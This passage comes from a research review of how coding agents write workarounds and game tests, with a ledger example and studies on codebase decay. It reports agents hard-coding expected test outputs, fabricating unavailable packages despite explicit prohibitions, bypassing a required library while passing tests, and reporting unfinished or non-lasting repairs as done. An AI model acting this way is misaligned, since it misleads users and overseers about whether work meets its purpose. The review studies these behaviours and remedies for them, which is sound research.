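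Hedging could also explain why evidence about a repository changes agents' behaviour so little. With L = 10 and c = 0.1, a guard is worthwhile as long as *p* is below 0.99. If evidence raises *p* from 0.80 to 0.98, the invariant is much more certain, but the guard is still worthwhile.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one condition and count the unnecessary guards:

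| Explanation | Experiment | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Habits from training code | Compare checkpoints from before and during reinforcement learning on the same tasks | Guards are already common before it starts and change little |
| Test rewards that favour guards | Train one copy on ordinary tests and another on tests that also require an error when an invariant is broken | The second copy writes fewer silent guards |
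| Graders who like robust-looking code | Give two copies opposite beliefs about which error handling the grader prefers | The copies differ in the direction of those beliefs |
| Too little of the repository in view | Show the agent proof of the invariant next to the line it must edit | Most of the guards disappear |
| Hedging | Keep the evidence fixed and vary the stated costs of a crash and a hidden fault | Guards become more or less common as the costs change |

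Højmark and colleagues have already built the experiment for graders, and reporting error handling separately would make it a more direct test. In the hedging experiment, a statement that hidden faults do serious harm can also read as an instruction not to write guards. Varying only how much harm a crash does would reduce that problem.

### What richer rewards can add

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every automatic grader measures only a stand-in for what people want. A good grader must be practical to run at scale, capture most of the user's intent, and stay reliable while a model trains against it. Tests meet the first requirement and largely meet the third, but they capture only a small part of the user's intent. The paper notes that the purpose of a change may depend on offline discussions, past project conventions or maintainers' expectations. Unwritten invariants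 usually come from these same sources.

One improvement is to train on better tasks. The team built an agent that filters out tasks with unclear instructions or with tests that don't match the instructions. Training on the remaining tasks raised scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro. But this filter can't supply a missing invariant, because instructions and tests that both omit the ledger rule still match each other.

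More demanding tests could help in some cases. *Code-A1* (2026) trains a test-writing model against a coding model. The coding model is rewarded for passing both the new tests and tests that exposed earlier failures. Such a test writer might generate the payment of 80 that exposes changes (b) and (c), but it would still need a way to determine that the payment should go through.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) rewards secure code using feedback based on concrete counterexamples. Its gains carried over to held-out evaluations much better than those from other automated security signals. But security is easier to target than unwritten invariants because many security rules apply to every project.

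Subtracting points for suspicious code is simpler but can backfire. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports that rewards based only on code analysers push models toward short or empty code. In one case, models learned that writing no code always counted as secure. A penalty for every exception handler would similarly encourage an agent to delete the handlers a program needs at its boundaries.

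Model graders can judge more than tests do, but the models being trained learn to exploit them. When the Qwen Team rewarded web pages using judges that read the code or looked at screenshots, the model produced longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem. That judge could detect a broken button, but it would miss a plausible but wrong default value unless it had the right value to compare against.

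For larger projects, the team graded code with an agent that writes and runs its own tests. Early versions often approved plausible code without running it, and the agent sometimes fixed bugs before grading the code. Better instructions raised the correlation between its scores and the projects' unit-test results from 0.49 to 0.60, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 0.54. These figures measure agreement with unit tests, so they don't show whether the agent can find faults that those tests miss.

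User feedback is the most direct source of unwritten rules, since a developer who knows an invariant can reject a patch that breaks it. One team collected more than 125,000 sessions in which senior engineers at its company worked with a coding assistant. The team used a language model to label each user reply as approval, rejection or neither, then trained a model to avoid behaviour that users had rejected. The trained model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same sessions. On an internal benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8%.

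But feedback works only for faults the user notices. Only 20% of replies, excluding the opening requests, were rejections. A user who accepts a result and moves on to a new request may count as approving it, so a silent fallback that nobody notices could be rated well.

If someone has stated an invariant, the reward can include it directly. In the ledger example, the training system could compare every stored balance with the sum of its entries after each test. Change (a) would pass, while (b) and (c) would fail. When a task involves several invariants, an all-or-nothing reward brings back the problem in Proposition 2, because few patches may keep them all. Partial credit for each invariant would distinguish a patch that keeps most of them from one that keeps none.

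## When a workaround counts as specification gaming

Under a broad definition, every workaround that passes the tests is specification gaming, because it meets the stated objective but misses the purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes cases where the scoring was reasonable but the designers left a constraint implicit, and an unwritten invariant is one such constraint. Google DeepMind (2020) treats both the reward and the training environment as part of the specification. This broad definition helps designers see what to fix, but it is less useful for judging a single patch, because an agent that honestly misdiagnosed a bug would also count as gaming.

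*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two behaviours that the usual terms conflate. One happens in training, when a model earns a high reward for behaviour its developers did not want to reward. The other, which the post calls task gaming, happens when a model cheats on a task given in a prompt. A user who catches an agent cheating has seen task gaming, but would need to know the training reward to say where the habit came from. Only task gaming is relevant when judging a single patch, and calling a workaround "cheating" implies that the agent had some understanding of what it was working around.

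### One patch, three possible histories

An agent could arrive at change (c) in the ledger example, which catches the error and shows the stored balance of 70, in at least three ways:

- It wrongly concludes that imported deposits are still pending, so 70 is the right figure and the comparison is too strict.
- It can't tell whether the page or the import job is at fault, so it gets the page working and tells the user that the two numbers disagree.
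- It finds that the import job bypasses `post_entry()`, but catches the error anyway because the test only needs the page to load. It then reports the crash as fixed.

The code is the same in all three cases. The first is a mistake, and the second is a weak stopgap because the page still shows no warning. Only the third is specification gaming. If that agent had told the user that the balance was still wrong, its work would have been incomplete, but it would not have misled anyone.

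A hard-coded answer is different. If the page recognises the account used in the test and returns the expected result, the patch is usually evidence enough, because no theory of the bug would lead an agent to write it. For the other cases, the evidence has to come from the rest of the run:

| Case | Reasoning before the edit | Report to the user | Response when told that balances must match entries |
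|---|---|---|---|
| Honest wrong diagnosis | Argues that 70 is correct | Describes the comparison as the bug | Revises the diagnosis |
| Guard under uncertainty | Leaves the cause open | Mentions the disagreement | Looks for the cause or asks |
| Fallback known to hide a fault | Identifies the import job, then turns to the test | Omits the wrong balance | Repairs the job, or looks for another way to pass |
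| Hard-coded answer | Works out what the test expects | Describes a general fix | Writes a real fix, or hides the answer better |

Researchers can avoid questions of intent by classifying runs according to what the agent did. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts a run as reward hacking if the agent hard-codes an answer or changes the test files. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it would miss all three histories of change (c). It also counts a run as reward hacking when the agent edits a faulty test and then submits a correct solution.

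### What the agent wrote and what it reported

Written reasoning is the most direct evidence of what an agent knew. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Agents could ignore the shortcut, but the study's two judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs. Where both judges agreed that reward hacking had occurred, another model judge looked for signs that the agent had recognised the problem. It found them in at least 88% of these runs for six of the seven agents.

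A model can recognise a shortcut without recognising that it is illegitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of such runs, which could mean that it saw nothing wrong. Gomez also cites research showing that models use information they never mention in their visible reasoning, so a model's failure to mention a problem is weak evidence that it didn't see one.

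*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also treats repetition as a sign of intent, because a model that hacks once in a run almost always does so again. Repetition makes an accident unlikely, but an agent that firmly held a mistaken belief would also repeat the hack.

An agent can make a false report to the user in good faith, even though such a report looks damning. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair faults in running applications. In one variant of a task, an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Agents reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs. In all 11, the agent had tested its repair, and the test had passed in the moment before the fault returned.

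In the main experiment, 782 of 3,000 runs ended with a repair that worked when the agent declared it finished but failed after a restart or when the fault was triggered again. Fu and colleagues count it as an exploit when an agent intentionally uses a temporary recovery in place of a durable fix. Intent can't be determined from the outcome, so they had four models judge the logs. On the 2,272 runs that all four judged, two found no exploits of any kind, one found them in 1.0% of runs, and the fourth in 3.2%. The fourth also flagged 68.3% of runs as at least suspicious, compared with 15.0% for the most lenient judge. If judges with the whole log disagree this much, a reviewer with only the patch has little chance of identifying intent.

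The remaining test is to tell the agent the purpose and see whether it changes its approach. Prasad and colleagues repeated their tasks with a warning against shortcuts that would not carry over to new data. Reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. Taking a shortcut despite such a warning, when an honest method is available, is fairly strong evidence of gaming.

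If an agent abandons the shortcut after being warned against it, the change is harder to interpret. The agent may have misunderstood the task at first, or it may be following the instructions as literally as possible, since they now include the warning. Explaining the purpose without naming the shortcut is more informative because it shows whether the agent recognizes that the two conflict.

### The gap between visible and held-out tests

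Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure gaming from test results alone. Their 30 tasks ask agents to build whole programs, from a small JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A second set, held out from the agent, checks the same features in combination. The measure is a subtraction:

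```
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed
```

The held-out tests add no requirements, and the specification given to the agent states that users will combine the features. A program that meets the specification should therefore pass both sets of tests and have a gap of zero.

The largest gap they describe came from a task to write a C compiler. One agent's program stored the expected results for the visible tests and looked them up instead of compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% and 43%, respectively. The program that managed the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

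Zhao and colleagues inspected and classified the agents' programs and found few such deliberate exploits. Much more often, a program's parts worked separately but failed when combined. In one database program, the code for joining tables and the code for grouping rows each passed its own tests. But the two shared no record of which columns existed, so a query that joined two tables and grouped by a joined column failed. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The missing record is close to a broken design invariant, since every part of a database has to interpret a column name the same way.

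Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately reward hacking in the database case, but they still call its 65-point difference a "reward hacking gap". The gap measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality. It doesn't by itself establish reward hacking, because a lack of skill can produce it as easily as a shortcut can.

Two of their other results suggest that skill matters a lot. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although all the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The researchers also added combined-feature tests to the visible set. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so those agents could do the work once a test required it. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which suggests that the agents found the combinations hard to build. A small gap doesn't prove quality, because the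 held-out tests are also a limited sample.

### A library that nobody calls

SpecBench's visible tests checked too little of the program's behaviour. In *Building to the Test*, by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), the tests checked the right behaviour in the wrong place. The researchers asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. A library does nothing visible until an application uses it, so the 222 tests ran in a browser against a small demo application.

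In the six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. The other 12 runs gave the agent a command that ran the tests and listed which ones failed, without showing their code. Eleven of these passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 12, the demo handled at least one of the table's main functions itself, such as sorting or row selection, and the library's version was either missing or unused. One run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

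Ma and colleagues disabled parts of a library and reran the tests to check that it was unused. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run, where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

Ma and colleagues say this isn't cheating, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would pass all of them. But the tests didn't check whether the behaviour was in the library, a requirement that the task description stated in every run. The agents therefore passed the tests without achieving the task's purpose, and it is uncertain whether they knew that.

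The evidence is mixed on whether the agents knew their code was incomplete. One agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew what it was leaving out. Yet the agents' final messages described complete libraries that the code did not contain. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had not noticed the difference. But an agent that wanted to appear successful would write the same message, so the false reports aren't evidence for either explanation.

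Half of the runs with tests also included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude bypassed the library in none of its three runs with the warning and in two of three without it. GPT-5.5 bypassed it in two of three runs with the warning and in all three without it. These are far too few runs to measure the warning's effect, and the version without the warning also dropped some other guidance.

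### Inventing a missing package

Researchers can remove some of the ambiguity by setting tasks that no honest solution can pass. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, made the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. EvilGenie, also from 2025, gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and found that cheating was concentrated on problems with faulty tests.

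*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, applies the idea to setting up software. Each repository needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. So if the tests passed, the agent had invented a replacement or altered the tests.

In all 16 runs without a rule, SetupX, an existing setup agent, running on Qwen3.5-Plus, fabricated stand-ins for unavailable packages. That alone is weak evidence of gaming, because developers often write such stand-ins in testing and nothing told the agent that they were unacceptable here. Matter then prohibited stand-ins in the prompt and stated that the correct outcome was to report that setup was impossible. The agent still fabricated them in 15 of 24 runs. When the same rule was in the repository's contributor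 guide instead, it did so in 21 of 24, partly because many agents never opened the file.

Some agents mentioned the rule and then broke it. One noted that it was not allowed to write a stand-in, then wrote one a few steps later, explaining, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." It is hard to tell whether the agent had misread the rule or was making an excuse, and Matter cautions that the logs show what agents wrote before acting, which may not be why they acted.

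Matter also built a simpler agent to test several remedies separately, with 16 runs for each model and condition. These are the numbers of runs that fabricated the package:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool only | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
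| Policy that also prohibits replacement packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Naming the prohibited act had a large effect on the agents' behavior, while a general statement of purpose alone had little. The agents apparently did not connect "do not game the tests" with "do not write this package". This is at least as much a failure of understanding as of honesty, and agents handle unwritten design rules in a similar way.

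Under the direct rule alone, Qwen fabricated the package in three of 16 runs and worked until the 60-step limit in the other 13. When it could also file a report that ended the run, it did so in 15 of 16 runs. The drop from three fabrications to none could be chance (p = 0.11), so the clearer benefit of the reporting option is that the user learns about the problem.

All these results come from small samples. The simpler agent faced only two impossible repositories, and its prompt put less stress on passing tests than existing tools' prompts do. Matter then tried the same remedy in two existing tools. In SetupX, it worked fully only after Matter made every action, including the report, a formal tool call. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still passed the tests after that change. None did once Matter also replaced the prompt and removed a per-step reminder to run the tests.

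Gomez ran a larger experiment on programming problems with faulty tests, using eight models and 360 runs per condition. Reward hacking fell from 23.6% of runs to 15.0% with a reporting tool, 9.7% with a written policy, and 5.3% with both. The share of problems solved did not measurably change. The tool alone helped here but not in Matter's experiment, possibly because the tool's built-in categories covered faulty tests but not missing packages.

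For a broken invariant, the equivalent of the reporting tool would be letting the agent submit "the cause is in the import job, which I was not asked to change" as an acceptable result. An agent with only one test to satisfy doesn't have this option, because the run counts as a failure if it leaves the test failing and explains why.

### Whether workarounds and gaming have one cause

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that skip the hard parts of a task, claim to have finished and sometimes cheat. It suggests that all of this comes from a learned tendency to seek apparent success, rather than from a coherent bad goal. On this account, training on work that was hard to grade rewarded many small habits that made results look good. When the author asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it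 had not. This suggests the model had the information to write an honest report, though it may have noticed the gap only when the question made it check.

The equal-reward argument also supports the view that hidden faults and hard-coded answers have a common cause, because a test that cannot distinguish them rewards both equally. The discarded compiler is an especially clear example, since the selection program had no intentions. It chose the lookup table because it compared only visible scores. The same comparison would favour a database of disconnected parts over a sounder one that passed fewer visible tests.

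The objection is that using one name for all of this leads people to the wrong remedy. An agent that patches the crash site because it never traced the bad value needs better diagnosis, such as the run-time traces that helped agents find causes in SymPy. A penalty for gaming wouldn't improve its diagnosis. *confusion around the term reward hacking* adds that even real task gaming need not come from a faulty reward. A model might learn persistence from well-designed tasks and then persist where it should give up, and fixing the rewards would not be enough to correct that. The label also makes statistics easy to misread. Anyone who takes SpecBench's average gap as a rate of cheating will greatly overestimate how often agents cheat.

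These positions conflict less than they seem to. Training can produce both careless repairs and deliberate exploits, and a careless repair isn't an exploit just because training produced it. A reviewer can tell from the code whether a patch works around an invariant, but calling the patch gaming also requires evidence from the run about what the agent knew.

If specification gaming and ordinary workarounds mostly had the same cause, training that reduced gaming should reduce workarounds about as much. Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when a task was difficult or impossible, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In Incident-Arena, a repair that did not last was the main recorded reason for failure in roughly 53 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 300 runs and 23 of GPT-6 Astra's. These failures fell by more than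 half but did not disappear. GPT-6 Astra is also the more capable model, and better diagnosis alone could account for the fall.

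## What repeated workarounds do to a codebase

Whatever led an agent to write a workaround, the code stays in the repository and later agents build on it. They usually start without the first agent's reasoning, so one workaround can lead to others:

1. The workaround leaves two versions of the same fact, and they can disagree.
2. A later agent reads both and finds nothing to show which one is wrong, so it treats both as intended.
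3. It copies one of them into new code, or adds a guard in case they differ.
4. Restoring the invariant now means changing more code, which makes another workaround the cheaper choice.

### The ledger after two more changes

Suppose the bank accepted change (b), which makes the statement page add up the entries itself. The import job still bypasses `post_entry()`, so the customer's entries add up to 120 while the stored balance is 70.

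The customer complains that the bank refused a payment of 80 although the page showed 120. A second agent receives a test that passes if the payment goes through. It sees that the page and the overdraft check calculate the balance differently, and copies the page's method:

```python
def can_pay(account, amount):
    return sum(account.entries) >= amount
```

This gives the right answer. (An agent that trusted neither figure might have allowed the payment if either one covered it, which would let customers overspend after an imported withdrawal.) But `post_entry()` still updates the stored balance, so the payment of 80 lowers it from 70 to −10.

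The bank then asks a third agent to charge overdrawn accounts a monthly fee of 25. The agent finds a field called `balance` that every payment updates, and uses it:

```python
def charge_overdraft_fee(account):
    if account.balance < 0:
        post_entry(account, -25)
```

| Event | Sum of entries | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|
| After change (b) | 120 | 70 |
| Payment of 80 | 40 | −10 |
| First monthly fee | 15 | −35 |
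| Second monthly fee | −10 | −60 |

The customer had money in the account until the second fee, which made the account truly overdrawn. Each of the three changes did what its author was asked to do. The bank originally needed to correct the import job and the balances it had damaged. Now it must also find and refund every customer it wrongly charged a fee.

### Agents that extend their own programs

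*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) measures how code changes when agents keep building on their own work. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, split into 196 stages. The agent starts with an empty directory, and at each later stage it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that handles Python at first, then JavaScript and C++, and by the fifth stage also Go, Rust and Java. An agent that assumes Python throughout its first version has to rewrite that code or work around it later.

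None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of stages. This score is strict because each stage also repeats the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make all later stages fail.

Orlanski and colleagues define structural erosion as the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

```
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
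erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of branching decisions plus one, so it grows much more slowly than the number of paths through a series of fallbacks. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and five functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. The total mass is 300, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

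| | Agents' programs | 473 human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time in | 77% | 53% |

In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the `main()` function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Seven command-line options each had their own near-identical pair of branches, although one shared helper function would have been enough.

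The agents' results are only roughly comparable with the human figures. The agents wrote small programs from scratch and added a feature at every stage, while the human figures come from commits sampled from existing projects, and many commits change very little. Nobody had people solve the same 36 problems, so some of the growth may come from the specifications.

Neither measure detects a broken invariant, since a long function can be correct. Duplication comes closer to doing so, because a programmer who changes a rule in six of its seven copies leaves two versions of the rule in the code. Duplicated code grew by 96% over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed.

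A prompt listing bad coding habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages the model passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Of the three models tested with this prompt, only GPT-5.4 produced code that improved between the first stage and the last.

### Whether stronger models write more bloated code

A code smell is a feature of working code, such as a very long function, that often points to a design problem. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) used an automatic detector to look for smells in solutions to 90 competition problems. They also examined whole programs from MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer. They report that more capable models wrote more bloated and more tightly coupled code. Programs that ran correctly were as likely to have structural flaws as programs that failed, and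 more detailed prompts did not help.

They also call the volume of code a near-perfect predictor of structural decay. This is partly expected, because a longer program has more places for a code smell to occur. The models in the competition experiment, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

SlopCodeBench reports mixed results for newer models. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, average erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and verbosity from 0.43 to 0.48. Between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5, erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 and verbosity from 0.50 to 0.32. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine bloat, and a developer's training choices may matter more.

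### The same task on human code and on agent code

If later stages go badly, the inherited code may be at fault or the later tasks may just be harder. To separate the two, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, gave agents the same task on two versions of a program. Their method, CodeThread, works like this:

1. Take a task from an existing benchmark and delete the bodies of the functions that the task concerns.
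2. Have an agent rewrite those functions from a description.
3. Keep the result only if it passes all the existing tests and has not already solved the benchmark's task.
4. Have the agent solve the task on its own version, and separately on the original human version.

Across four models and four benchmarks, the agents solved fewer tasks on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Averaged over the models, the solve rate fell by 4 percentage points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

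Each agent attempted each task only once per version, so chance explains some individual differences. But in the 454 cases where an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, 64% of the successes were on human code, while chance alone would have produced a nearly even split.

Patel and colleagues then found that standard measures of the first change, such as complexity and length, did not predict which version would succeed, but changes to input checks and error handling did. When the agent's rewritten functions differed from the originals in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). The agent was also more likely to succeed only on the human code when its second edit was longer on its own code than on the human code.

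Some of these differences are the guards and silent fallbacks described earlier. In one C program, a function that moves data within a cluster originally returned a failure code when the move failed. The agent's version searched the error message for certain keywords and, if it found them, printed the error and carried on, which made the follow-up test fail. In a TypeScript program, the agent's version added a setting that could disable a menu option. When the agent later added a second option, it copied this guard as if it were part of the design, and all nine follow-up tests failed because a dialog never opened.

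Such cases account for only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used a model to examine 262 cases in which a second change failed on the agent's code but succeeded on the human version, and the two versions differed in more than style. In 86% of these cases, the difference was still fully present after the second change, but the model traced the failing test to it in only 21%. The causes of most of the other failures are unknown.

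### Whether inherited failures explain the gap

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to sequences of three tasks. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and once from its own. The developers' patches keep the earlier tests passing, so if one of those tests fails when the agent starts from its own patches, the agent's code is responsible.

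Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. All ten combinations solved fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own code. The table separates tasks by whether the agent's starting code already failed a test from an earlier task:

| Agent's starting code | Later tasks | New and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | New and earlier tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
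|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

When the code inherited from agents passed every earlier test, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents do worse on inherited agent code mainly because earlier changes left some behaviour broken. They also measured six properties of those changes, including size and complexity, and none predicted when agent code would make the next task fail. CodeThread reports a similar result for standard maintainability scores.

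The conclusion needs care because "left broken" covers several kinds of failure. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so a feature was missing. In another 26%, the tests failed on missing names or mismatched function signatures, which can happen when an agent chooses a different interface from the developers'. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. These cases are the most like a ledger with a wrong balance, and their loss on the new task was 4.4 points.

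The agents also never saw the tests they had failed, so the 1.9% measures how often an agent repairs a fault that nobody has reported. Rerunning a project's old tests after every change would reveal many of these faults.

In one case, an agent had to add a function to unidiff, a library that reads lists of changes to files, so that the library could accept text held in memory. The developers had wrapped the text so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent instead split it into lines, which removed the line endings and failed the hidden tests. Its next task was to make the library's main constructor accept text too. The agent wrapped the text correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it read its earlier function and copied the line-splitting, leaving the same fault in two places.

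Passing the earlier tests does not guarantee sound code either. An agent had to make a scheduling library, parse_crontab, work under Python 3, which no longer has the built-in function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent edited only the code that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But when code that the developers added later was combined with the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed because that code relied on the missing replacement. This setup is slightly artificial, since a developer working on the agent's version would have noticed the missing name immediately.

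CodeThread seems to contradict SWE-Maintain, because it kept only agent code that passed the existing tests and still found a gap. Task size may explain some of the disagreement. Solutions to the SWE-bench Pro tasks in CodeThread changed about 11 functions on average, whereas half of the developers' patches in SWE-Maintain changed 17 lines or fewer. CodeThread's agents also rewrote functions inside large, mature projects, where other code may rely on behaviour that no test checks. Changing an error code in such a function breaks a tacit invariant, but a study that sorts code by test results would count the change as sound. SWE-Maintain's own estimate is also consistent with a small loss, since the 95% interval for the new task alone, in the last row, runs from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1.

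### Evidence from established projects

Studies of real projects have found much less damage. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, tracked the number of architectural smells in 74 open-source Java projects for six months before and six months after the projects began to use coding agents. They compared the change in each project with the change in 77 similar projects that had no visible sign of agent use. Architectural smells are problems in how the parts of a system depend on each other, such as circular dependencies between packages or packages that do too many jobs.

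The number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82), while the amount of code grew 12.8% more than in the comparison projects. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, because only the denominator changed. The flat total is informative but not conclusive, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. Circular dependencies also far outnumber the other types of smell, so changes in the other types would barely affect the total. The analysis tool ran out of memory on the largest projects, so they were the most likely to drop out.

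They contrast their result with an earlier study of 806 projects that adopted the code editor Cursor. In those projects, warnings from code analysers rose by 30% and complexity by 41%. But the projects also grew by 28.6%, so warnings per line barely changed.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracks individual changes, using 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 90 days of a merge, developers had reverted 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ measurably from the human rate. No agent's code needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human code.

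The follow-up measure has the same weakness as smells per line. Claude Code had the lowest rate, but its typical pull request was nearly ten times as long as a human one. The agents may also have received easier tasks. The measure also counts a silent fallback as a success if nobody discovers it within 90 days.

Broken import rules may also be a sign of decay, but Ghimire and Damian found only 14 new violations in 7,480 commits, too few to tell whether agent-assisted commits cause more of them.

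### How the results can all be true

The studies measured different kinds of damage. All three changes to the ledger are short, add almost no complexity, and create no circular dependency. An architectural smell detector would therefore miss them, even if the bank was charging fees to customers with money in their accounts. The 240-line `main()` function would raise SlopCodeBench's erosion score, but it wouldn't create a circular dependency between packages. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, though they did not test this.

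Unlike the benchmarks, the live projects also had human review. In SlopCodeBench and SWE-Maintain, an agent's change became the starting point for the next task even if it had failed its tests. In a live project, maintainers can reject such a change. In Kraishan's data, they merged 43% of Copilot's pull requests and 54% of Devin's, compared with 76% of the human ones and 83% of Codex's. The revert rates cover only merged changes. Reviewers may reject a pull request for many reasons, but they probably kept out some of the worst code before later changes could build on it.

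Time and the share of agent-written code also matter. Agents wrote all the code in SlopCodeBench, but much of the code in the Java projects, which averaged about 45,000 lines, predated their work and gave the agents a structure to follow. Copying can help in such projects, because an agent that imitates sound code spreads it.

Six months may also be too short for the damage to appear. In SWE-Maintain, the loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, but three tasks are too few to show whether it keeps growing. The feedback should be strongest in a project that agents start from scratch and maintain for years with little review, and none of these studies followed such a project.

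## Writing invariants down for agents

The second and third agents in the ledger example each found two figures for the same balance, and nothing in the repository showed which was right. The agents would have known from a few lines of text, which a team can put in an instruction file, a comment beside the code, or a decision record (a short document that explains one design decision and the reasons for it).

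Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found that 26.3% had an instruction file (AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md) in the main folder. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, 59.6% had one. Decision records are rare in open-source projects, according to research that Ghimire and Damian cite.

### How the text reaches an agent

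Instruction files load automatically, so the model doesn't have to look for them, but they need the right name. In McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), Claude Code read CLAUDE.md automatically but read AGENTS.md only if CLAUDE.md imported it. Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026. Zarzycki found that in most projects with both files, one file points to the other.

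Claude Code also loads a CLAUDE.md file from a subfolder when the agent works on files there. A rule in the ledger's folder would therefore load at about the time an agent needs it, but it would never load for an agent that worked only on import jobs in another folder.

An agent sees a decision record only if it opens the file. Dang and colleagues found that agents often don't look, even when the prompt tells them to. A link in the instruction file makes a record easier to find. Records are a good place for the options a team rejected, which the code can't show. For example, a commit message explains why Django reverted `distinct()`, but an agent has little reason to read it.

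An agent sees a comment only when it reads the surrounding code. Whoever wrote the import job had no need to open the file containing `post_entry()`. They would have been more likely to see a comment on the `entries` field, because the job uses that field directly.

### What fades during a long session

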